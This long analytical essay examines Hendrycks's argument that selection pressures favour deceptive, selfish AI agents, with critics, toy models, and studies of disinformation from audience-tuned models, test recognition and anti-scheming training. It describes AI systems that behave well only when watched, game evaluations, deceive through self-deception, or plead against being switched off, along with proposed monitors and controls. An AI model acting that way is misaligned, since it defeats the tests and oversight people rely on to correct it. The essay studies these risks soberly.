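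Hendrycks uses examples from animals and plants to show that deception can arise without a designer. The killdeer, an American bird, feigns injury to lead predators away from its nest. Some flowers look like female insects, so males try to mate with them and pollinate them in the process, though no flower intends to trick anyone. These flowers attract pollinators by appearance alone, whereas Butler's red clover gives its bee nectar. The flowers are a more useful comparison than the killdeer because the insect they fool also determines which of them reproduce. A developer who copies whichever agents look best on a test is in the same position as the insect.

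Human societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without eliminating either. Hendrycks explains this using the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's observation that predatory people "usually don't dare to express their predatory tendencies". They behave well when they might be caught, so they escape punishment and pass on their inclinations. Hendrycks concludes that selection against selfish behaviour has limited effect on any agent that is flexible and knows when it is being watched.

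Boehm's evidence is less gloomy than this suggests, because punishment can protect a group even if it leaves the inclination to bully untouched. A would-be bully who never dares to act does little harm. In *Moral Origins* (2012), Boehm also argues that punishment by the group helped to give humans a conscience, and so changed their motives as well as their conduct. Hendrycks's fear applies only if oversight ends, either because overseers lose interest or because the agent becomes too powerful to punish. He compares such an agent to a prisoner who is calm and cooperative in prison and returns to crime on release.

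### How a test can concentrate hidden selfishness

Suppose a developer has 1,000 agents, of which 900 are cooperative, 80 are openly selfish and 20 are secretly selfish. The secretly selfish agents behave well whenever they suspect a test. The developer's test removes 95 per cent of the openly selfish agents, 5 per cent of the secretly selfish ones and none of the cooperative ones.

| | Before the test | After the test |
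|---|---|---|
| Cooperative agents | 900 | 900 |
| Openly selfish agents | 80 | 4 |
| Secretly selfish agents | 20 | 19 |
| Selfish agents as a share of all agents | 10% | 2.5% |
| Secretly selfish agents as a share of selfish agents | 20% | 83% |

The test is well worth running, since it removes 77 of the 100 selfish agents. But the developer sees open selfishness fall by 95 per cent and may think the population is safer than it is. A second run would remove only about five of the remaining 23 selfish agents, because most of them are the kind the test cannot detect.

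However, secret selfishness has not spread. The number of secretly selfish agents has fallen by one, although their share of the whole population has risen from 2.0 to 2.1 per cent. For the deceptive trait to become more common over time, as Hendrycks expects, secretly selfish agents must also leave more copies than cooperative ones.

Suppose after every test the developer copies the survivors until there are 1,000 agents again. The table shows how the share of secretly selfish agents changes, first if they have no advantage in copying, and then if their weaker side-constraints give them 10 per cent more copies than cooperative agents.

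| Rounds of testing and copying | Secretly selfish share, no advantage | Secretly selfish share, 10% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 17% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 64% |

If secretly selfish agents have no advantage, even a test that catches one in twenty of them each round eventually eliminates them. They spread only if their advantage is greater than about 5.3 per cent, which is enough to outweigh the losses. If the test caught 10 per cent of them each round, they would need an advantage of more than 11 per cent.

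An agent that hides its aims must pass up opportunities whenever it might be observed. Simulations of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Information-theoretic models of deception* suggest that the size of such disadvantages matters. A very small group of deceivers, present only briefly, could tip a population from cooperative towards exploitative strategies, but whether the deceivers could establish themselves depended heavily on how much deceiving reduced their payoffs. Hendrycks gives reasons to think that hidden selfishness is advantageous, but whether selection favours it depends on how large the advantage is and how often testers would catch it, and he estimates neither.

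### Honesty checks and self-deception

A developer might do better to examine an agent's beliefs than its behaviour. Hendrycks supposes, for the sake of argument, that developers can read those beliefs reliably and ensure that an AI system asserts only what it believes. They could then uncover a dangerous plan by asking the system about it.

Hendrycks thinks evolution could defeat even a check on an AI system's honesty, because people deceive themselves and an AI system could too. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers argues that self-deception evolved as a way of deceiving others, since someone who believes a falsehood shows none of the signs of lying. Hendrycks mentions a survey in which 94 per cent of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field. An AI system could likewise sincerely believe that a dangerous plan was safe for people. It would then pass the honesty check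 and have no reason to report the plan.

The survey is weak support for this. At least 44% of those academics overrated their own work, but that is very different from carrying out a plan without knowing it. A self-deceived agent will also pursue its real aim badly unless something in the system represents that aim and guides its behaviour, which would give an inspector something to find.

The simpler part of Hendrycks's point does not depend on Trivers. An honesty check compares what an agent says with what it believes, so it cannot detect beliefs that are sincere but mistaken. Selection would make this problem worse if developers discarded every agent that admitted doubts about its plans and kept the confident ones, since some of those would be confident because of their mistaken beliefs.

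### Where the first deceptive agent comes from

Boudry and Friederich argue that this reasoning is circular. They agree that a selfish agent that understood how people were selecting it would hide its selfishness to escape domestication. But an agent has a reason to hide selfishness only if it is already selfish. Hendrycks set out to explain how selection would make AI systems selfish, and deception cannot be part of that explanation if it presupposes selfishness. The example of the 1,000 agents has the same problem, because it begins with 20 secretly selfish agents and does not explain how they became selfish.

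Boudry and Friederich add that, for the process to be Darwinian, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, without the increase ever prompting designers to select against it. They know of no convincing reason to expect this. They accept that a deceptive AI system could cause a catastrophe in some other way, but natural selection would not then be the cause.

The charge of circularity succeeds against a claim that selection creates selfishness from nothing, but it is weaker against a claim about which traits spread. Natural selection never accounts for the first appearance of a trait. A mutation produces the first resistant bacterium, and the antibiotic then lets its descendants take over. Hendrycks likewise needs a source of deceptive variants, but it does not have to be selection.

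Hendrycks suggests that an AI could become deceptive through training for a task that calls for deception. Meta's Cicero, an AI agent built for the negotiating game *Diplomacy*, would cooperate with a human player and then betray them. An agent could also change after release. If it has slight selfish tendencies and gains power, it could find that selfish behaviour helps it and become more selfish. Such an agent deceives nobody during testing, so a better test at that stage would not help.

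Hendrycks's best candidate for how selection could favour deception starts with training, in which people reward answers they believe to be true. Suppose a trainer is wrong about five questions in a hundred. A system that answers every question truthfully scores 95, while one that gives the expected answers scores 100. Training then favours telling people what they want to hear, and a system can acquire that habit without being selfish.

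Experiments with robots show that selection can also produce misleading signals in agents far too simple to have motives. *After 150 years of watching*, a review of research on animal and artificial behaviour, describes how Dario Floreano and colleagues evolved robots that could signal to one another. The robots foraged for food, and deceptive strategies emerged when unrelated robots competed as individuals. This happened without anyone first adding a selfish robot to the population, although the scoring rewarded each robot for its own success.

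The robot experiment avoids the circularity for deception in the biological sense, which requires only that a false signal benefit the signaller. It gives less support to Hendrycks's main fear, because deception undermines domestication only when it fools the breeder. The robots misled their rivals but never the experimenters, who counted the food each robot found and selected on that basis.

### Whether a language model has a stake in being copied

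Boudry disagrees with *Evolvable AI*, which a group of biologists published in April 2026, on the same issue. *Evolvable AI* claims that existing AI systems already show "deceptive competence" and that this makes it harder for people to tell which systems are safe. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes this claim and complains that it comes without a reference. He argues instead that language models learn from text written by people, who often lie, and continue whatever kind of story they are given. A model placed in a story about a rogue AI writes what a rogue AI would say, just as it professes undying love in a romance.

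Boudry then says that a Darwinian account would need deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations and pass the trait on. He thinks selection currently works against deception, because laboratories retrain models that behave deceptively. As evidence he cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that companies are racing towards better alignment (closer agreement between what AI systems do and what people want), since newer models score better on alignment tests.

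Retraining does exert selective pressure against deception, and Hendrycks says too little about it. But laboratories can retrain only against deception they have noticed. Scores on alignment tests would rise if the models had improved, but also if they had only become better at taking the tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, passed emissions tests because their software detected the tests and lowered emissions during them.

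In their July reply, Müller and colleagues argue that it matters little whether deception evolved or came from training, because either way it gives an AI system leverage over people. The system could use that leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to copy itself with heritable variations, and uncontrolled evolution could then begin.

Boudry answered that the word "deception" is misleading here. In biology, a deceiver gains something at the expense of the deceived. A moth with false markings on its wings doesn't know what it is doing, but its genes have a stake in the result because moths with convincing markings leave more offspring. A language model "has no such stake once deployed", since its future copying doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. He quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who points out that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures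 and training procedures, rather than on whole systems struggling to survive.

This is a good reply to the idea that a model lies to stay alive, but it is weaker as a general claim about copying. Developers keep some models in service and withdraw others, and they often use people's ratings of one model's answers to train the next. If misleading answers earn higher ratings, the habit of giving them can pass to later models. The habit would persist in the parameters and the training procedure, as Drexler's remark suggests. A false answer that nobody rates or reuses has no effect on later models, so Boudry is right about a large share of what deployed models do.

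In a passage that Boudry quotes from their original paper, Müller and colleagues argue that a laboratory may select for docility, but the platforms that use its models may then select for engagement, virality or slipping past filters. Boudry replies that this is breeding by people with bad intentions, and compares it to tobacco companies making cigarettes more addictive. He is right that it is a form of breeding, but an experiment can test whether it requires bad intentions.

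### Models tuned to win customers, votes and attention

Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University ran such an experiment in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They had two small language models, one from Alibaba and one from Meta, compete for approval by writing sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Another language model played the audience, in the roles of various people who compared rival texts and chose between them. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning texts. In one version of the training, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each text.

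El and Zou next checked whether the texts had become less truthful or more harmful. Their main results were these:

| Setting | Gain from training | Change in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% larger share of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

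The misconduct appeared even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. No one in the experiment wanted disinformation, and the models did not have to be selfish at the start. The training rewarded texts that appealed to an audience, and inaccurate texts were sometimes more appealing. This is the best evidence so far for one part of Hendrycks's argument, that competition for approval can favour deception nobody asked for. It also answers the charge of circularity, at least for this kind of deception.

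The percentages are relative, so they do not show how common the misconduct was, and disinformation can nearly triple and still be rare. The audience was also unusually easy to fool, because its members never received the product or lived under the politician they had chosen. Real customers can return a faulty product and warn other people. A penalty for false claims, like the charge for wrong answers in the simulated market, might have reversed El and Zou's result.

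The models misled their audience but did not hide this from the researchers, who could find the false claims by comparing each text with its source. A regulator could check advertisements in the same way. Hiding deception from overseers is a separate ability that depends on recognising when they are looking.

### Models that recognise tests

In 2023 Hendrycks called it "conceivable" that an AI agent could learn to detect a test. Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked language models to tell them apart. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. The models are now several generations old, so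 their scores are better read as a minimum for current systems.

Recognising a test does little harm unless it changes what a model does. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, examined this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained models to consult written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction or withholding relevant information, before acting. In tests unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

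That is a large improvement, and it supports Boudry's view that laboratories select against deception with some success. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers varied this awareness, models took fewer covert actions the more aware they were of being tested. Some of the improvement therefore probably reflects better recognition of tests, though the researchers could not say how much. This is the pattern Hendrycks took from Boehm, but it does not show that the models were protecting selfish aims, since they may simply have learned to behave carefully in a certain kind of situation.

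Believing that nothing is real can also make a model behave worse. Suppose a developer tells a model that a security exercise is a simulation, but a configuration error has left the model connected to the internet. The model might discount signs that the systems it attacks are real and break into them, without trying to hide anything.

Such a model would do damage openly while pursuing a task that people had set it, so harmful behaviour need not involve deception or a hidden aim. But open misconduct is easier to discover than concealed misconduct, so a developer who counted only the discovered cases would underestimate how common concealment is. In the example of the 1,000 agents, a developer who studied only those removed by the first test would find 76 openly selfish agents and one secretly selfish agent.

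The obvious way to prevent such recklessness is to train models to notice when a supposed simulation is real, so that they stop before they harm anyone. But a model that learns this well will also be better at noticing when it is being tested in a situation presented as real.

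## Proposals to stop or redirect the selection of machines

Hendrycks considers many remedies besides better tests, and Butler and Moravec had proposed remedies before him. People can get rid of the machines, change the rules under which machines compete, or change what makes a machine fit. The three writers differ mainly in which of these they propose.

### Butler's war and the Erewhonian ban

In his 1863 letter, Butler demands "war to the death" against every machine and a return to "the primeval condition of the race", which would leave selection with no machines to act on. He offers no plan, and he treats any reply that the war is impossible as proof that people are already enslaved, so that objection cannot count against his proposal. He does make a sensible point about timing, since people can give up a machine easily only before they depend on it.

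Taken literally, the proposal would also abolish the lever and the wedge, which the letter lists among the earliest machines. In his 1865 article, Butler rejects the idea of humans without tools, writing that every known people has weapons and cooking utensils and that a race without them would be "not men at all".

*Erewhon* describes a more moderate ban. The Erewhonian who wrote the treatise against machines fears none of the existing ones, only the speed at which they are changing. He wants to destroy every improvement of the last three hundred years and would have preferred five hundred. He admits that the effects would be terrible, because suddenly losing steam power would be like doubling the population without any more food. After years of arguing over a type of mangle used by washerwomen, the Erewhonians settle on a limit of 271 years, just long enough to include the mangle in the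 ban.

A civil war follows and is said to halve the population. The enemies of machinery use every known improvement in weapons and invent several new ones, at the urging of the Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion. The joke anticipates Hendrycks's argument about armies, since even people fighting to abolish machines cannot risk fighting without them. They disarm afterwards because they have destroyed their opponents and have no neighbours with better weapons. A country with rivals could not count on either condition.

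Another law in the novel shows how a ban can fail. A prophet persuades the Erewhonians to eat meat only from animals that died naturally or killed themselves. Pigs and sheep soon run onto butchers' knives. When a judge allows killing in self-defence, harmless animals start to attack their owners. Magistrates convict some owners of cattle and sheep but can rarely prove anything when a dog did the killing. The ban on machines is easier to enforce because an inspector can check what kind of machine someone owns, whereas only the owner may know how a sheep died. Rules for AI that depend on what an agent intends are also hard to enforce, because intentions are hard to check.

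### Moravec's taxes and built-in laws

Moravec wanted to change the rules rather than ban the machines. He told Platt in an interview that if people reversed the growth of technology, "most of us would starve".

Moravec proposes to tax robot industries and distribute the proceeds to everyone through the social security system, gradually lowering the retirement age "towards birth". He also mentions an alternative from James Albus, who ran the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards. Albus wanted to give every citizen shares in trusts that owned the automated industries. Under either scheme, people would no longer need to be useful to machines to eat. Humans would keep control of the tax laws because robots would have no vote.

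Moravec would also build the law into the companies' minds. In his design, powerful modules plan what a company will do, while much simpler ones determine which outcomes it finds desirable. Lawmakers would put their rules, perhaps the whole of corporate law, into the simple modules, with weightings to settle conflicts between them. A company built this way would not want to cheat, but it might still find "creative interpretations" of the rules. Lawmakers would therefore need a period of adjustment to make the companies follow the rules' intended spirit.

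To deal with failures, Moravec relies on the police and antitrust clauses he described to Platt. The police clauses change what makes a company fit, because a company that breaks the law loses its suppliers as well as facing punishment. Human customers have a similar effect, since a company that sells nothing they want cannot pay its taxes and goes out of business.

Moravec expects small self-governing communities, which he calls tribes, to tax the companies, and he recognizes that a tribe that charges too much will drive its companies away. He thinks tribes will learn to moderate their demands, as past tribes did when they overburdened the land. But companies, unlike land, can move to a tribe with lower taxes. Suppose that a company could pay 60 per cent of its profits in tax and still prosper, and that moving would cost it the equivalent of 5 per cent of its profits. If another tribe charges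 10 per cent, the company's present tribe cannot charge much more than 15 per cent without losing it. The lowest tax on offer therefore limits what other tribes can charge, however rich the company is, and Moravec himself expects poorer countries to attract industry by undercutting richer ones.

Moravec's account of advertising raises a more serious problem. He expects companies to build models of human psychology accurate enough to steer customers "like adults redirecting toddlers". Those customers are also the voters who write the companies' laws. A company that nudged them towards lower taxes might gain more than it could from any new product, and built-in laws would prevent this only if the people who wrote them had foreseen the method. Moravec admitted to Platt that the system was unstable and added that the best minds of the twenty-first century would have to work on the laws.

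### Hendrycks's measures inside the agent

Hendrycks proposes measures that target the goals developers give an agent, the mechanisms inside it, and the institutions around it. He says each measure has flaws.

Goals that look harmless can still go wrong. Hendrycks describes a dog in Paris that was given a steak in 1908 for saving a child from the Seine. It kept rescuing children, and people later realised that it was pushing them into the river first. In a boat-racing game, an AI agent that was supposed to finish the course instead circled the same three targets because this scored more points, even though it hit other boats and caught fire. Achieving the intended goal can also do harm, since an AI system that helps people with everything may leave them unable to manage without it.

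Hendrycks proposes a "moral parliament", a simulated assembly inside the AI system where representatives of different moral theories bargain and vote on what the system should do. Each theory gets seats in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. In his example, utilitarianism gets 40 per cent of the seats, Kantianism 30 and virtue ethics 30. The utilitarians might want to replace humanity and the Kantians would forbid it, but the two could agree to keep humans alive and make them as happy as possible.

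Hendrycks says only that a moral parliament would probably make catastrophe less likely. The bargain in the example is also fragile, because a company that disliked the parliament's decisions could change them by adjusting a few numbers. The utilitarians need allies if they have 40 per cent of the seats, but with 51 per cent and simple majority voting they can proceed with the replacement alone.

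An artificial conscience would be a separate module that examines the actions an agent is considering and removes the immoral ones. Its advantage over tests is that it would work even when nobody was watching. Hendrycks points out that it must be robust enough to stop the agent from destroying it. Moravec's built-in laws are similar, but he puts them in the part of the machine that decides what it wants. The conscience instead blocks actions that the agent may still want to take, which gives the agent a reason to look for ways round it.

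Developers could also look inside the agent for dangerous plans. Hendrycks warns that neural networks may remain too complex for people to understand, and suggests using other networks to inspect them. Developers would then need to be able to trust the inspecting networks as well. He also concedes a more general weakness: "For any internal constraint put into place, evolutionary pressure may try to subvert it."

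All these measures change an agent without changing which traits help agents spread, so Hendrycks also needs institutions. A careful company can give every agent it sells a conscience, but if customers leave as a result, its rivals' agents will spread instead.

### The AI Leviathan and regulation

Hendrycks's most unusual proposal is an "AI Leviathan", a group of cooperative AI agents that would band together, with human help, against any agent that tries to seize power. The name comes from the sovereign power in Thomas Hobbes's political theory. Early humans banded together in the same way against bullies, who might otherwise have dominated them as the strongest male capuchin monkey does when he eats first and chooses his mates. Weapons helped because they let a weak person defeat a strong one. Hendrycks recommends building the technical means for an AI Leviathan before unsafe designs become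 entrenched.

Hendrycks admits that the Leviathan fails if one agent is stronger than all the others combined. It can also fail against a weaker agent if some of the others stay neutral. For example, if the strongest agent holds 45 per cent of all power, the others can defeat it with their combined 55 per cent. If a fifth of that 55 per cent stays neutral, the coalition has only 44 per cent and loses.

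The agents might also collude against people. Hendrycks therefore wants them to depend on humans, as the algae inside a coral depend on it. The algae give the coral up to 90 per cent of the organic material they make, and receive shelter and nutrients in return. Humans would have little to offer advanced AI systems, so developers would have to create the dependence artificially, for instance by making human wellbeing necessary for the systems to work properly. Hendrycks expects the systems to eventually evolve out of this dependence, but thinks it could help in the short term.

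Hendrycks's Leviathan needs many agents with different goals, so that none can dominate and collusion is difficult, but he thinks this variety also intensifies selection. Moravec's antitrust clauses create the same tension, because breaking up one large company produces more competitors.

Hendrycks recommends that governments adopt rules for AI like those for aircraft. He notes that aviation rules are "written in blood", meaning that regulators learned from crashes. He wants AI rules to be written before disasters happen, which means writing them with less evidence. He cites treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to show that rival states can agree to limit a danger, though he grants that those dangers remain.

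Regulation can change what makes an agent fit. Suppose breaking a rule earns a company $1 million and regulators catch one violation in twenty. A fine of more than $20 million makes violations unprofitable on average, so even an agent told only to weigh fines against profits would obey. If better concealment cuts the detection rate to one in two hundred, the fine must exceed $200 million.

The table sets his main proposals beside their closest predecessors.

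| Proposal by Hendrycks | Closest earlier proposal | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Moral parliament | None in Butler or Moravec | The agent's goals |
| Artificial conscience | Laws built into corporate minds (Moravec) | The actions open to the agent |
| Automated inspection | Screening of robot programs in simulation (Moravec) | Which agents people release |
| AI Leviathan | Police clauses (Moravec) | What makes agents fit |
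| No rights for AI systems | No votes for robots (Moravec) | The rules of competition |
| International agreement to reduce competition | None in Butler or Moravec | The rules of competition |

Moravec had proposed explicit countermeasures before 2023, combining internal controls with collective policing. Hendrycks also proposes reducing competition itself, whereas Moravec wanted companies to keep competing under rules that benefited people.

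### Three recommendations

Hendrycks ends with three practical suggestions. He wants more research on AI safety, which would help people "cull unsafe AI agents". He would give AI systems no rights for the next several decades, and would avoid building any that can suffer or that deserve rights. He also urges companies and countries to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to "extinguish competitive pressures".

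Hendrycks's reason for withholding rights from AI systems follows from his argument about selection. People influence which systems spread partly by switching some off, and a right not to be switched off would prevent this. A system that pleads for its life may survive because it pleads, whether or not it feels anything. His advice not to build systems that can suffer is harder to follow, because developers would need to know which systems can suffer. Companies may also profit from companions that seem to have feelings.

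Cooperation is the only one of the three suggestions that would remove the cause of the problem as Hendrycks describes it, but it is also the one a single laboratory or government can control least. He hopes that a shared danger will make rivals set aside their differences, as an outside threat sometimes does among animals and people. For that to happen, the rivals must agree that the danger exists and fear it more than they fear each other.

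### Whether any constraint would survive selection

These proposals seem to undermine the argument that prompted them. If selection weakens every constraint, it should also weaken consciences, inspections and treaties. But if people can make such constraints last, selection may never become the dominant force that Hendrycks fears.

Hendrycks argues that safety measures can work together even though each is flawed. He borrows the "Swiss cheese model" from accident prevention, in which each measure is a slice of cheese with holes in it. If the holes are in different places, a danger that gets through one slice can be stopped by another. During a pandemic, for example, masks, distancing and vaccines all let some infections through, but together they slow the spread.

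Adding a second check to the earlier example of secretly selfish agents supports him. With a 10 per cent advantage in copying and one test that caught 5 per cent of them, the selfish agents gained 4.5 per cent on the others each round and made up 64 per cent of the population after a hundred rounds. With a second, independent check of the same strength, each round multiplies their numbers relative to the others by 1.10 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.993. The two weak checks together outweigh the copying advantage, so the selfish agents slowly lose ground and make up about 1 per cent of the population after a hundred rounds.

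This answers the objection because constraints need only remove harmful agents faster than those agents increase their share of the population. Anything that weakens selection lowers the rate of removal required.

However, the calculation assumes that the two checks fail independently. If both rely on the same signs, the second catches only agents that the first has already caught, and the harmful trait spreads as before. Selection also favours agents that get past the checks. The pandemic is therefore a better comparison than the cheese, because viruses evolve to escape vaccines. A new kind of agent that evaded both checks would have its full 10 per cent advantage until someone devised a third check.

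The checks also cost money, and companies decide whether to keep them. A company that drops a check saves money immediately, while the harm may come later or fall on other people. Internal measures therefore last only as long as laws require them, and countries without such laws put pressure on those that have them.

Competition does not always erode laws. Aircraft makers have competed for decades without persuading regulators to abandon certification. A constraint erodes when those who drop it gain by doing so, and an enforced rule can turn that gain into a loss. The claim that selection wears down every constraint is therefore too strong, but Hendrycks needs only the forecast that companies and governments will fail to make enough constraints worth keeping. Evolutionary theory cannot settle that forecast, because it is a judgement about politics.

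### From cooperation to deterrence

By 2025 Hendrycks was relying less on goodwill between countries. In March of that year he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state which tried to dominate the world through AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks and could end by bombing the project's data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also want governments to keep advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists.

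Deterrence reduces what a state can expect to gain from racing ahead. In the earlier example of two armies deciding whether to give AI weapons more autonomy, each did better by going ahead, whatever the other did. If going ahead reliably provoked an attack that cancelled the benefit, holding back could become the better choice, even if neither side trusted the other.

But the threat of sabotage works only against projects that rivals can see, and a mistaken accusation could start a war. It also does little about the slower process in Hendrycks's 2023 paper, where ordinary companies hand over one decision after another to AI to save money. None of them makes a bid for world domination, so there is no obvious moment for sabotage. The strategy also encourages some forms of competition, since it advises the United States to make more of its own AI chips and to bring AI into its armed forces.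 In 2023 Hendrycks wanted to eliminate competitive pressure, whereas the later strategy is meant to keep it below the point of catastrophe.

### Pacing the frontier

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. Hendrycks expects people to lose control over the next generation at that stage. The signatories work for the companies that would have to slow down, so their appeal to a government fits his view that competitors find it hard to stop on their own.

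Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar appeal in September. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) quotes and endorses Amodei's warning that commercial incentives can produce a "race to the bottom". Karpf adds that regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others, which implies that regulation can change what makes an AI system fit.

Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out a plan for legislation. Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on what developers and societies choose to do, and he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. He proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model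 to help build the next one.

Most of this resembles the aviation model, with officials able to intervene before a system causes harm. The wait is different because it reduces the number of generations. Suppose that a laboratory produces a new generation every four months, or thirty in ten years. Adding a 75-day wait to each generation would cut that to about eighteen. If the ratio of harmful systems to others rose by 4.5 per cent in each generation, it would be 3.7 times as high after thirty generations and 2.2 times as high after eighteen. Delay alone would only slow the spread. To reverse it, evaluators would have to use the time to find harmful systems and keep them out of the next generation.

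National Review's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described the plan's reception outside Anthropic as chilly. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) asked who would benefit most from the rules. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is meant to restrain.

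There are grounds for the suspicion. Karpf had already pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, while preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a $30 trillion market. Rules that impose fixed costs also favour large companies and could protect the leaders from new competitors. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take a fifth of the revenue of a company that earned $100 million, but 0.04 per cent for one that earned $50 billion.

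The waiting period is harder to explain as regulatory capture. It applies to a laboratory only when that laboratory has a much stronger model, so it would often apply first to the leading laboratory, and a rival three months behind could use the delay to catch up. Anthropic has also dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did, so it has an honest reason to prefer a rule that binds all laboratories.

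A rule can enrich the company that proposed it and still make selection less dangerous, so Amodei's motives do not settle whether the plan would work. Much depends on who writes the tests and who can change them, because if the laboratories do, the systems that spread will be the ones that pass their own makers' tests. Even independent American regulators could not impose the wait on a laboratory in China, so the plan would need a foreign counterpart to remove the pressure that Hendrycks thought most dangerous.

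## Whether replacement by machines would be progress

Proposals to slow or redirect AI development make sense only if the replacement of humans by machines is worth preventing. Some influential technologists believe that it will happen and that it will be good. These are separate claims, since a person could expect replacement without welcoming it, or find it attractive while doubting that it will happen.

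Writers on succession often combine the claim that machines will replace humans with the claim that they should. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, defines "handoverism", a word then spreading in Silicon Valley, as the idea that humanity "will, or should" hand control of its future to AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes a man who builds AI at a large laboratory and separates the two claims. He thinks nobody can now stop superintelligence and that it will leave humanity permanently without power, but he adds, "It's not my preferred outcome." He accepts this loss of power mainly because he fears extinction more.

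### Butler's satire and Moravec's welcome

In his 1863 letter, Butler praises the machines before he calls for their destruction. He predicts that people will look up to them as morally superior beings, free of jealousy and greed, and that "sin, shame, and sorrow will have no place among them". This praise is hard to take at face value, since a steam engine is free of jealousy only because it has no feelings. The same is true of a pocket watch, so a lack of human vices is not enough to make replacement by machines count as progress.

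Butler also mocks the opposite reaction, horror. In *Erewhon*, the man who wrote the treatise against machines is horrified at the thought that anything could supersede his race, and says he would be just as horrified to learn that his remotest ancestors were not human. Readers who accepted Darwin's theory already believed that about their own ancestors and had come to terms with it. Butler never says in his own voice whether replacement by machines would be good.

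Moravec says that replacement by machines would be progress. In *Mind Children*, he writes that what awaits humanity is "not oblivion" but a future that people today might best call "supernatural". When Platt suggested that the machines would bring about humanity's demise, Moravec replied, "I don't consider it a demise." He called the robots "a continuation of us" and said they would no more mean human extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before it.

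The comparison with children leaves out how the older generation disappears. Parents usually die of causes unrelated to their children, and humanity carries on. Moravec's machines would take over a planet where people were still living, and those people might leave no human descendants. His answer therefore depends on whether machines that have inherited human culture still count as humanity in the sense that matters.

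Moravec's argument from survival also depends on whether the robots count as survivors. He told Platt that an unstable sun, an incurable disease or a large comet will sooner or later confront humanity with something it cannot deal with, unless people change themselves fundamentally. That is a good reason to settle other planets or alter human bodies, but if the robots don't count as survivors, it is no reason to accept replacement. He also asked whether anyone really wants "more millennia of the same old human soap opera", but people who enjoy human life as it is can answer yes.

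Moravec expects the machines to preserve the people they displace. In a book extract that accompanies Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, an expanding "cyberspace" absorbs whole biospheres, whose inhabitants live on as simulations without noticing. Moravec considers them more secure than before, but they would be secure only as long as what he calls their "powerful patrons" found them interesting.

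Moravec is less consistent about consent. He told Platt that he only wants to give people the choice of whether to buy a cleaning robot, then one that learns, then one that claims to be conscious. Yet he also compared people like himself to mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder, and said of those who dislike the boulder that "they'll get used to it!" Both descriptions could be accurate, since people can make every purchase voluntarily without ever being asked whether they want the final result. Similarly, in Hendrycks's second story, each company chooses to delegate a little more, which leads to a loss of control that no one chose.

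### The reasons of Page, Schmidhuber and Sutton

Hendrycks replies to three contemporaries. Larry Page's view is known mainly from the physicist Max Tegmark's account, in *Life 3.0* (2017), of an argument between Page and Elon Musk. According to Tegmark, Page thinks that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome will almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free.

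Jürgen Schmidhuber finds comfort in the idea that humans are a tiny part of a grander scheme that is leading the universe toward greater complexity. But complexity is a poor measure of value. A modern war is more complex than a medieval one, and nobody thinks it is better for that reason.

Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award in 2025, explained his reasons at length that September in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He began with an argument that succession, either to AI or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable:

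1. No government or organisation rules humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The first step closely resembles Hendrycks's premise about competition, and Hendrycks could accept the other three as likely. Sutton then said that some possible outcomes would be bad, and treated how to feel about them as a further question. He therefore separates the two claims more carefully than Hendrycks's quotation suggests, in which Sutton calls the development of superhuman AI "beyond humanity, beyond life, beyond good and bad".

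Sutton's first reason for feeling positive is that AI would complete the long human effort to understand the mind. He then asks Patel to take "the point of view of the universe". Plants, animals and people are replicators, which copy themselves without understanding how they work, while AI systems are designed and will be able to design others. Sutton counts the change from replication to design as the fourth great stage, after the formation of stars, planets and life. He says people can choose whether to see the machines as offspring and feel proud, or as strangers and feel horrified. He also thinks humanity's record is poor, and that having been here first does not entitle us to control the future.

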